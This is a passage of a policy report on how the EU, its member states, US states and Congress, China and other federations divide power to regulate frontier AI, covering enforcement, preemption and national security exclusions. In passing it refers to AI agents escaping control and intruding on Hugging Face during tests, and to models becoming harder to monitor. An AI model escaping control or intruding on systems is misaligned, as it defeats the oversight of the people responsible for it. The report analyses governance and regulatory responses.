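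In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, an infringement. This is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency power over models, but it would do little against an agent already running inside a company. Articles 91 to 93, as adopted in 2024, also contain no express power to enter a laboratory or stop a training run.

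Enforcement began in August 2026 for newer models but starts only in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### National authorities, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel

Member states carry out most of the rest of the Act. Each must name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). The notifying authority approves and monitors the bodies that check certain high-risk AI systems before companies sell them. The market surveillance authority oversees systems already on the market and can investigate them, order corrections and take them off sale. One market surveillance authority in each country also serves as the single point of contact for the Commission, the other member states and the public.

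Member states have organised this work very differently. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found that they had mostly given the tasks to existing institutions. France plans to involve 14 bodies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, whereas Poland and Lithuania each chose a single market surveillance authority. Poland is building a new institution for this role. Existing regulators know their own sectors, but a firm whose product spans several sectors may have to deal with more than one regulator.

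The AI Board is one of two advisory bodies that connect the EU and national levels. It is an intergovernmental body with one representative from each member state. It helps national authorities apply the Act consistently, and the Commission must consult it before evaluating a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Board endorsed rules that will give it an elected chair with a two-year term.

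The Commission selects the experts on the Scientific Panel. If the Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which can lead to an evaluation. National authorities can also use the Panel's experts, though they may have to pay for them. Neither the Board nor the Panel can give orders to companies.

### One model and two hiring tools

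Suppose that an American company, A, offers a frontier model in the EU. An unrelated firm in Vienna, B, uses A's model to build a program that sorts job applications. A then starts to sell a similar program. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists hiring tools that sort job applications as a high-risk use. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75* determines who supervises each tool.

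| Product or user | Supervisor | Part played by the other level |
|---|---|---|
| A's frontier model | AI Office | National authorities can ask it to act |
| B's hiring tool, built on A's model | National market surveillance authority | The AI Office can obtain information about the model |
| A's own hiring tool | AI Office | National authorities can ask it to act and must help with inspections |
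| An employer that uses either tool | National market surveillance authority | The AI Office takes over only if the employer belongs to A's group and uses A's tool |

If B's tool ranks women below equally qualified men, the Austrian authority has to find out whether the fault lies in B's program or in A's model. B may not know, and A may refuse to explain. If the authority still cannot get the information after making every appropriate effort, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which then enforces access. The AI Office has 30 days to pass on whatever it considers relevant, so the national investigation depends on the Office's judgement.

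If the same fault appears in A's tool, the Austrian authority cannot take enforcement action against A. It can send the AI Office a request that names the company, describes the facts and gives its reasons. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request, but it has up to four months to answer and may decline.

If A's tool counts as high-risk, incident reports about it also go to the AI Office, which forwards the relevant information to the country where A or its legal representative is based. If A's representative is in Dublin, Ireland receives that information even when the job applicants were Austrian. Austria would at least learn of a withdrawal beforehand, because the AI Office must notify the authority in any country where it plans to restrict a system.

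The amending law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers over systems from the same provider as their model. The amendment made those powers exclusive and extended them to systems from companies in the same group as the model's provider, so A cannot choose its supervisor by moving the hiring tool into a subsidiary. If A bought B, supervision of B's tool would move from Vienna to Brussels. The amendment also gave the AI Office supervision of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, which the Commission already supervises under another law.

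National authorities kept authority over several fields even where one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, critical infrastructure such as power supply, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. The reason given in the EU's recitals is that some of these sectors have specialised supervisors. The exceptions also keep the AI Office out of some of the state's most sensitive work.

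The Commission had defended the transfer partly on the grounds that it would require fewer staff. In a presentation to national officials, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it estimated that it would need 53 additional full-time staff for the new supervisory work, 15 of whom could come from other posts. It estimated that the member states would need 117 staff in total to do the same work. If those figures are right, central supervision takes less than half the labour, which is the kind of saving that counts under the comparative efficiency test. However, the Commission was estimating the benefits of a transfer to itself.

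The procedure for the transferred systems is unfinished. The AI Office will be able to request information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and fine the systems' providers. A draft implementing regulation covers the details, including access to the file and limitation periods. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, broadly supports the provisions on both but asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. People who have seen a problem inside a company may stay silent if the company can later identify them from the file.

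None of these authorities can yet enforce the high-risk rules against either hiring tool, because the amending law postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Bans such as the one on emotion recognition in the workplace already apply.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the requests from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found that earlier supervision had been very cooperative, but that the AI Office now assumed companies had already prepared. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office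 also opened channels for whistleblowers and complaints and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

By late November the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. A Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Rapporteur, whose report Uuk relays, that the questions concerned the number of safety incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

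The EU could demand answers about the summer's incidents, while most of the world could only request them. But four months after the Hugging Face intrusion, the Commission was still asking the companies how many incidents there had been. An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the strictest duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. It said the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results, and called on the Commission to go beyond information requests to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

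Checking takes staff, and the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described could manage several investigations as small as METR's, which took three people six days. But the unit also has to follow new models from every provider, and a company under threat of a fine may cooperate less than OpenAI did with METR.

The amending law's recitals call on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent technical staff. But they do so "without prejudice" to the EU's budget negotiations, so they do not guarantee any posts.

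### Late national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Commission had reminded every government of the deadline about five weeks earlier, in *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and had also asked them to report on each authority's staff and funding and on national penalty rules. A month after the deadline, only seven countries had appointed a regulator, according to ECO's *Portugal is not alone*.

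Progress since then has been slow. By 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine member states with both types of authority, 12 with only part of the arrangement in place and six with none. In November 16 governments were still late, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of reporting by Politico. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had named no authority, and the other ten had made provisional decisions that needed formal approval. The Commission confirmed these figures, which leave 11 member states with a final decision 15 months after the deadline.

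The figures came out the week EU leaders were due in Dublin for their first joint meeting on AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, wrote to the Commission asking it to open formal proceedings against the governments that had not met their obligations. Such proceedings can end in the Court of Justice.

Liisa Pakosta, Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, said that a central EU authority for AI oversight would be the best arrangement after the Commission criticised Estonia for its delay, as ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports. She also said that Estonia was already making the necessary changes, that decisions could come early in the next parliament's term, and that the EU had contributed to the delay by amending its own laws. She said Estonia and the Finnish prime minister were leading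 efforts on the issue at EU level.

Her statement suggests that some governments would gladly hand over a task that requires money and expertise. It is weak evidence by itself, because she was explaining a missed deadline and, in that report, did not mention cost. The 2026 amendment is stronger evidence, because governments in the Council approved it and so gave up work for which the Commission thought they would need 117 staff. Both cases concern supervision by officials, so they do not show that governments would be equally willing to strengthen an elected body above the state.

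### Reluctance or lack of capacity?

A government may miss an AI Act deadline because it dislikes the law or because it cannot find enough staff, and telling which requires evidence beyond the missed deadline.

Some of the evidence points to a shortage of money and experts. "Most member states are almost broke," said Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, in PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act*. He added that public authorities were losing AI specialists to companies that pay far more. But if money were the main cause, the smaller and poorer countries should have been the slowest. Latvia, Lithuania and Cyprus were among the seven countries that ECO listed in September 2025, while Germany, France and Italy were not. Austria and Belgium, both rich, still had no authority in November 2026.

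Naming an authority also costs little compared with staffing it, but it requires agreement between ministries, existing regulators and sometimes regional governments, and then usually a national law. Austria, Belgium and Germany are federations, and France had to divide the work among many bodies. A lack of this kind of administrative capacity fits the pattern better than a lack of money.

Governments can be late even on projects they want. The EU has a €30 billion programme to support seven large AI computing centres, which would bring investment to the countries that host them. The agency in charge has postponed its deadline twice. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026), the latest postponement was because member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit the money.

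Many governments also had reason to wait. In September 2025, when Commission officials were giving mixed signals about a postponement, 31 digital rights organisations blamed the Commission for feeding national hesitation, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. Germany later suggested a longer deadline for naming authorities, or a pause before the Commission opened proceedings. Ireland, though among the first to appoint a regulator, supported considering this idea further in comments that appear in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The July amendment then cited the delay in appointing authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and the postponement made those appointments less urgent.

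Of the six countries with no authority, Hungary is the clearest case of reluctance. In 2025 it passed a law allowing facial recognition at Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits. An independent regulator might have had to act against this government policy. The available evidence shows no similar conflict in the other five countries, where administrative difficulty and low priority are more likely explanations.

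The delays leave the Commission's exclusive legal powers over frontier models intact, but they affect countries that want to use those powers, because a request about A's hiring tool has to go through the national point of contact. If Austria still has no market surveillance authority on 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to B's tool but nobody in Austria will be able to enforce them.

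## How do the United States and other large states divide power internally?

In the United States, the states legislated first, whereas the EU passed one law for the largest models and then struggled to get its members to set up their part of it. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, but Congress has not. Since 2025, federal politicians have argued over whether to override the state laws, copy them or leave them alone. The outcome also matters to other countries, because they depend on American law to control what happens inside American laboratories.

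### How federal law displaces state law

Article VI of the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so it overrides conflicting state law. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states by statute from regulating a certain subject, and courts then decide how much the ban covers.

Federal law can override state law even without a clause that says so, which is called implied preemption. Sometimes Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it has left the states no room, as the Supreme Court found for the registration of foreign nationals in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). More often the issue is conflict preemption, where a state law fails because nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), federal rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices, so a plaintiff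 could not use local law to hold Honda liable for choosing something other than airbags.

A state law does not conflict with federal law merely because it is stricter. If Congress required one audit a year and a state required two, a developer could obey both by doing two. Companies that want a single national rule therefore need Congress to expressly override stricter state laws.

The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress cannot preempt state laws simply by ordering state legislatures not to pass them. A preemption clause has to give private parties rights or impose duties on them, which is easier to show when the federal law itself regulates AI developers than when it only bars states from acting.

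An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can override state law only if the president is using a power that the Constitution or a statute already grants. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reopen a case to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Agency regulations can likewise preempt state law if Congress has given the agency that power, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court refused to defer to a drug regulator that had merely declared state lawsuits preempted.

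A president can still pressure states by having the Justice Department challenge their laws in court or by withholding grants where Congress has left the executive discretion to do so. Either tactic can make a legislature hesitate well before a judge rules.

### Three state laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects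 employees who disclose serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California objects to a similar federal limit on state rules.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026. Its main addition is an annual audit by an outside party to check whether the developer has kept its promises.

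These laws let states set rules, demand information and fine companies. None lets an official halt a training run, and apart from Illinois's audit, they rely heavily on what companies report about themselves.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The first attempt to block state AI laws was a 10-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, which offered no federal rules in return. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it.

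President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also declared states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed federal preemption, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

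White House opposition was enough to stop an AI bill in Utah without federal preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had once worked at Google, had proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required child protection plans for widely used chatbots and let whistleblowers sue. In a February letter, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a committee of Utah's House without dissent but then died in the state's Senate. Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

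On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The first detailed response was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but still let them regulate how models are used. In exchange, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), it offered safety plans, incident reports, outside audits and $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models.

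The draft drew objections even from people who liked its safety rules. Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but harmful overall as written because its preemption was so broad. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to attack other state laws. People also disagreed about how the draft would affect state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave them in place, while Trahan's office said it would "federalize" them, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

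On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. That doctrine is uncontroversial, but it is hard to identify a federal scheme that Colorado's law conflicts with, because Congress has passed no general AI law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

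Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but in May, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills and introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It sorts developers into tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below.

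| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over 36 months | Public safety framework; annual outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
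| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

In the annual audit, an auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework, so a company could pass by promising little. In the ongoing assessment, a verification organisation must judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are adequate. The test of adequacy in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one, and the people who would bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

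The federal bill is tougher than California's law in some respects. SB 53 treats a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so an escape like the one in July would be much more likely to count, although the bill does not define "loss of control". It also allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

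If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict its development, its release or its use inside the company, a power that the states lack. A first order could last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, no other federal authority could restrict a model on these grounds.

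The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing OpenAI or METR reported about the Hugging Face intrusion came close to that, so a Secretary who wanted to stop OpenAI's tests in June would have had to argue that the agents might soon do far worse. After the intrusion, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

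In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases of AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI seeks the maximum penalty under the state's general unfair competition law, and a claim under that kind of law would survive.

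The clause could leave a gap if better methods made smaller models dangerous. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so the official could not extend the federal duties to those models, and Section 9(b) might also stop the states from regulating them. California's legislature could fix the same problem with an ordinary amendment.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary, but not yet the full text, of a rewrite that would change Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. The rewrite would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems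 to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### An audit in Illinois

An example shows the difference between the two versions. Suppose a developer, D, sells its models in Illinois, earns $10 billion over three years and spends $15 billion on AI development. Illinois requires D to have an outside audit every year.

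The first issue with Section 9(b) as introduced is the meaning of "new". It might mean obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, so Illinois's audit requirement would survive because lawmakers had already approved it. Or it might mean obligations beyond those in the federal law, so the requirement would not survive. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading because it names Illinois's law as a target, but a court would give more weight to the statute's wording.

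If Illinois's audit duty is preempted, D still needs an annual audit under federal law and, as a very large developer, a verification organisation. But the federal audit duty starts a year after enactment, so if the preemption clause took effect immediately, D might have no audit duty until then.

Illinois would also keep part of its enforcement power. Its attorney general could opt in to receive D's federal reports, sue D for breaking the federal rules and collect penalties. The state would normally have to notify the federal government first, and if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, Illinois's case would have to wait. Illinois could no longer decide what an audit must cover, but it could still help punish a company that failed to have one. German states similarly administer federal statutes they did not write.

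Under the federal floor, Illinois's audit requirement stands if it is more protective than the federal one. This is harder to judge when the two laws differ in several respects than when they differ in one. The Illinois terms in the following table are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Federal bill | Illustrative state law | More protective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of audits | Every year | Every six months | State |
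| What the public sees | Summary and redacted report | Summary only | Federal |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation | Federal |

If a judge compares the laws feature by feature, D must have two audits a year, publish the redacted reports and face the federal penalties. If the judge compares them as wholes, only one law applies, and it is unclear how many extra audits would make up for a smaller penalty or a shorter public report.

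The November summary, as press reports describe it, leaves open who would make that comparison. Existing federal laws assign such decisions in different ways. The federal law on financial privacy lets states give consumers greater protection and has a federal agency, now the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, decide whether they have done so. The Clean Air Act lets California determine that its vehicle standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, but the state then needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency. That arrangement lasted for decades, until Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's waivers in 2025.

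The Commerce Department would have more technical knowledge than most judges and could rule before D had to comply. But its officials would answer to the president, and a president who wanted fewer state AI laws could appoint people inclined to find those laws less protective. Courts are better protected from such pressure, but they are slower, and judges in different parts of the country might disagree for years. D could also wait until Illinois sued and only then argue that the state's law was invalid.

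Congress could avoid the ranking by letting every state law stand unless a company cannot comply with both that law and the federal one. D would then meet both sets of audit requirements, using one audit where a single report could satisfy both. This rule is the easiest to apply, but it gives companies the least uniformity, because California, New York, Illinois and any state that legislates later could each ask D for a somewhat different report.

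### Which legislature does each side trust?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants one standard across all 50 states. Matt Schruers, its chief executive, argued at a debate on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and make incompatible demands. His example was laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. He also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

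CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those figures cover AI laws of every sort. The argument about small businesses barely applies to the frontier laws, because the compute threshold exempts such firms.

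The legal scholar Kevin Frazier has also made a democratic case for federal authority. When California regulates how a company trains a model, it changes the product that people in Texas use, and Texans have no vote in California. On this argument, only Congress represents everyone affected. The argument has less force in court than in politics, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a Californian rule on pork even though farmers in other states raised almost all the pigs. It may also support authority above the national level, which its American supporters may not want, because Australians use the same models and have no vote in Congress.

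OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass closely matching laws that together amount to a national standard and give Congress a model to adopt. New York's decision to amend its law to resemble California's fits this pattern. Companies get fairly uniform rules without waiting for Congress, but only as long as no state departs from them, and Illinois added an audit requirement. OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). This support suggests that OpenAI cares more about having one set of rules than about which legislature writes them.

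Fiefia would divide the work by subject, leaving catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. This roughly follows Oates's theorem, since it centralises the matters with the largest spillovers. The June draft instead distinguished between developing a model and using it. That distinction is hard to maintain because developers settle much of a chatbot's behaviour towards children during training, so a state that may regulate only use has to ask for changes to training that it cannot directly require.

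Fiefia also defends the states as places to try out rules, and he objects to freezing their laws for three years, as the June draft proposed, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". The July summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for its preemption, so the bill as introduced would have bound the states for longer on the subjects it covers.

EPIC accepts a federal law if it builds on the strongest state protections. Alan Butler, its director, would let judges resolve direct contradictions between federal and state law under ordinary conflict preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's November summary moves toward both groups' positions, but this makes the bill less useful to CCIA, because under a federal floor companies would still have to follow every stricter state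 law they already face.

| Position | Who should write frontier safety rules | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Congress, with light rules | Give way |
| CCIA | Congress | Give way |
| OpenAI | Matching state legislatures, then Congress | Should not differ much |
| Fiefia | Congress for catastrophic risks; states for most other harms | Survive outside catastrophic risk |
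| EPIC | Congress, building on the strongest state laws | Survive unless they directly conflict |

Almost everyone in this dispute would accept rules from Congress if they liked the rules. They disagree about how far Congress should be able to block state rules, and their positions depend partly on who they expect to control Congress. Trahan proposed the floor 16 days after Democrats won both chambers. But party explains only part of the disagreement. The Senate's 99 votes in 2025 came from both parties, and the White House's letter to Utah opposed a Republican's bill in a Republican state. The administration has also tried to use orders and grants to achieve what the Senate had refused to enact.

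Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act expires with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Fiefia and Butler doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

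The states may act faster than Congress. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, which gives supporters of laws like Illinois's more places to pass them. Each new state law makes a single national standard more attractive to companies, but it also makes a federal ceiling on state rules harder to get through Congress, because more states would have laws to lose.

### Central control and local pilots in China

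China does not have this dispute, because the central government can take back any power the provinces hold. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, can annul local regulations that contradict national law. The Communist Party also controls the appointment of provincial leaders, so an official who defied Beijing on AI would risk their career.

The main rules in China come from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Under measures it issued with six other bodies in 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The regulator's provincial offices examine a model first, then pass the file to the national office in Beijing, which makes the final decision. A company that only builds an application on an approved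 model can usually register it with the provincial office. The EU divides authority similarly, but a member state such as Austria has legal rights against the EU that no Chinese province has against the central government.

Local governments in China have more freedom to promote AI than to restrict it. Shenzhen and Shanghai both adopted regulations on the AI industry in 2022, before the national rules on generative AI. Shenzhen's let companies test some low-risk products that have no national standard yet, and Shanghai's provide for leniency over minor violations. Beijing can extend such a pilot to the whole country if it works or end it if it fails. China can therefore learn from local differences without needing a court to decide whose law prevails.

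A Chinese province has little reason to look for a danger that Beijing has not made a priority, and no local election would reward it for doing so. Illinois legislators, by contrast, can require an audit that Washington does not want and defend the decision to voters. The remedy that Ponce-Rodríguez and colleagues describe, control by national party leaders, would not correct this weakness in China, because it works only when those leaders need votes across the country.

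The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. As in the EU, the rules are hardest to apply to a model that its developer keeps in-house. Chinese authorities could probably stop a training run anyway, because they have many other ways to put pressure on a company, but there is no published rule that developers or foreign governments could use to predict when they would.

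### Other federations

Elsewhere, the frontier developer is usually abroad, so provinces and national governments have less to fight over. Most federal constitutions would also settle a dispute more clearly than the American one. Brazil's lets the national government legislate on information technology, and India's gives its parliament power over every subject the constitution does not list. Australia's parliament can regulate trading corporations, a power the High Court has read broadly. In all three countries, the national legislature could probably regulate frontier models without taking any power from the states.

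States and provinces matter more for the use of AI because they typically run schools, hospitals and police forces. Ontario has legislated on AI in its public sector and Quebec on automated decisions that use personal data. Canada's federal government proposed a broader law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. California and New York passed frontier safety laws when Congress failed to act, but Canada's provinces did not do the same. California could regulate frontier developers effectively because several are based there, whereas a province without one can do little more than restrict what is sold or used within its borders.

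## What do governments keep for themselves on grounds of national security?

Governments that share power over commercial AI have kept national security for themselves. California can demand a safety plan from OpenAI, but it cannot regulate what the US armed forces do with OpenAI's models. Likewise, the EU's AI Office cannot regulate what member states' armies and intelligence services do with AI. Keeping national security separate limits what a higher authority can learn about frontier AI, because soldiers, spies and office workers can all use the same model.

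### The legal exclusions

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is "the sole responsibility of each Member State", but the Court of Justice has read this narrowly. *Privacy International* (2020) concerned a British law that let ministers make telecoms companies hand over customers' data in bulk to the intelligence agencies. The Court held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security, and that EU privacy law applied because the state was imposing duties on private companies. EU privacy law does not cover work that an agency does with its own staff and equipment. EU law would probably also apply if a government ordered an AI developer to keep its users' conversations for the security services.

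Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' powers over national security intact, even when a private contractor does the work. It also excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A system that also has a civilian purpose must comply.

| Situation | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army buys a version made only for choosing military targets | No |
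| The company sells the same program to insurers | Yes |
| The army buys the insurers' version and uses it for targeting | Yes for the company, no for the army's use |
| The army lends its own version to police looking for stolen lorries | Yes, and whoever puts it to that use must comply |

The last case falls under the Act because ordinary police work does not count as national security.

The EU AI Act's national security exclusion refers to AI systems, the products that companies build around a model, and does not mention general-purpose models. A provider that sells its model in the EU therefore has the usual obligations to the AI Office, even if its main customer is an army. A model that a defence ministry trained for itself and never sold would almost certainly fall outside the Act, however much computation it took, so a member state could build one without telling the EU.

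The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, a country "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. A government may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence agencies, but national defence is outside the convention altogether. The security exemption depends on the activity and is not limited to systems used exclusively for security, so a government can exempt its intelligence agencies' use of a commercial model that the convention otherwise covers.

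### One model for civilians and soldiers

Such exclusions work well for missiles, which have no civilian buyers, but less well for a model that can find flaws in software, because the search is much the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls advanced cyber capabilities a critical asset for the EU's security and warns that attackers could turn them against its infrastructure. Under the AI Act, a model's potential for misuse in cyber attacks is a systemic risk that its provider must assess, so the AI Office's civilian mandate already covers some subjects that security agencies regard as theirs.

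The overlap causes the most trouble in testing. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the tester has to know which answers are right, and those answers are state secrets. Since 2024, specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, have tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting. Cyber tests raise a similar difficulty because the most realistic ones use unrepaired flaws, and an intelligence agency that knows of such flaws may want to keep them secret for its own operations. A civilian supervisor can therefore be legally responsible for a risk it lacks the knowledge to measure.

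### Who can test models before release?

| Body | Basis for seeing unreleased models | Source of classified knowledge | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Agreements with companies | US agencies | None |
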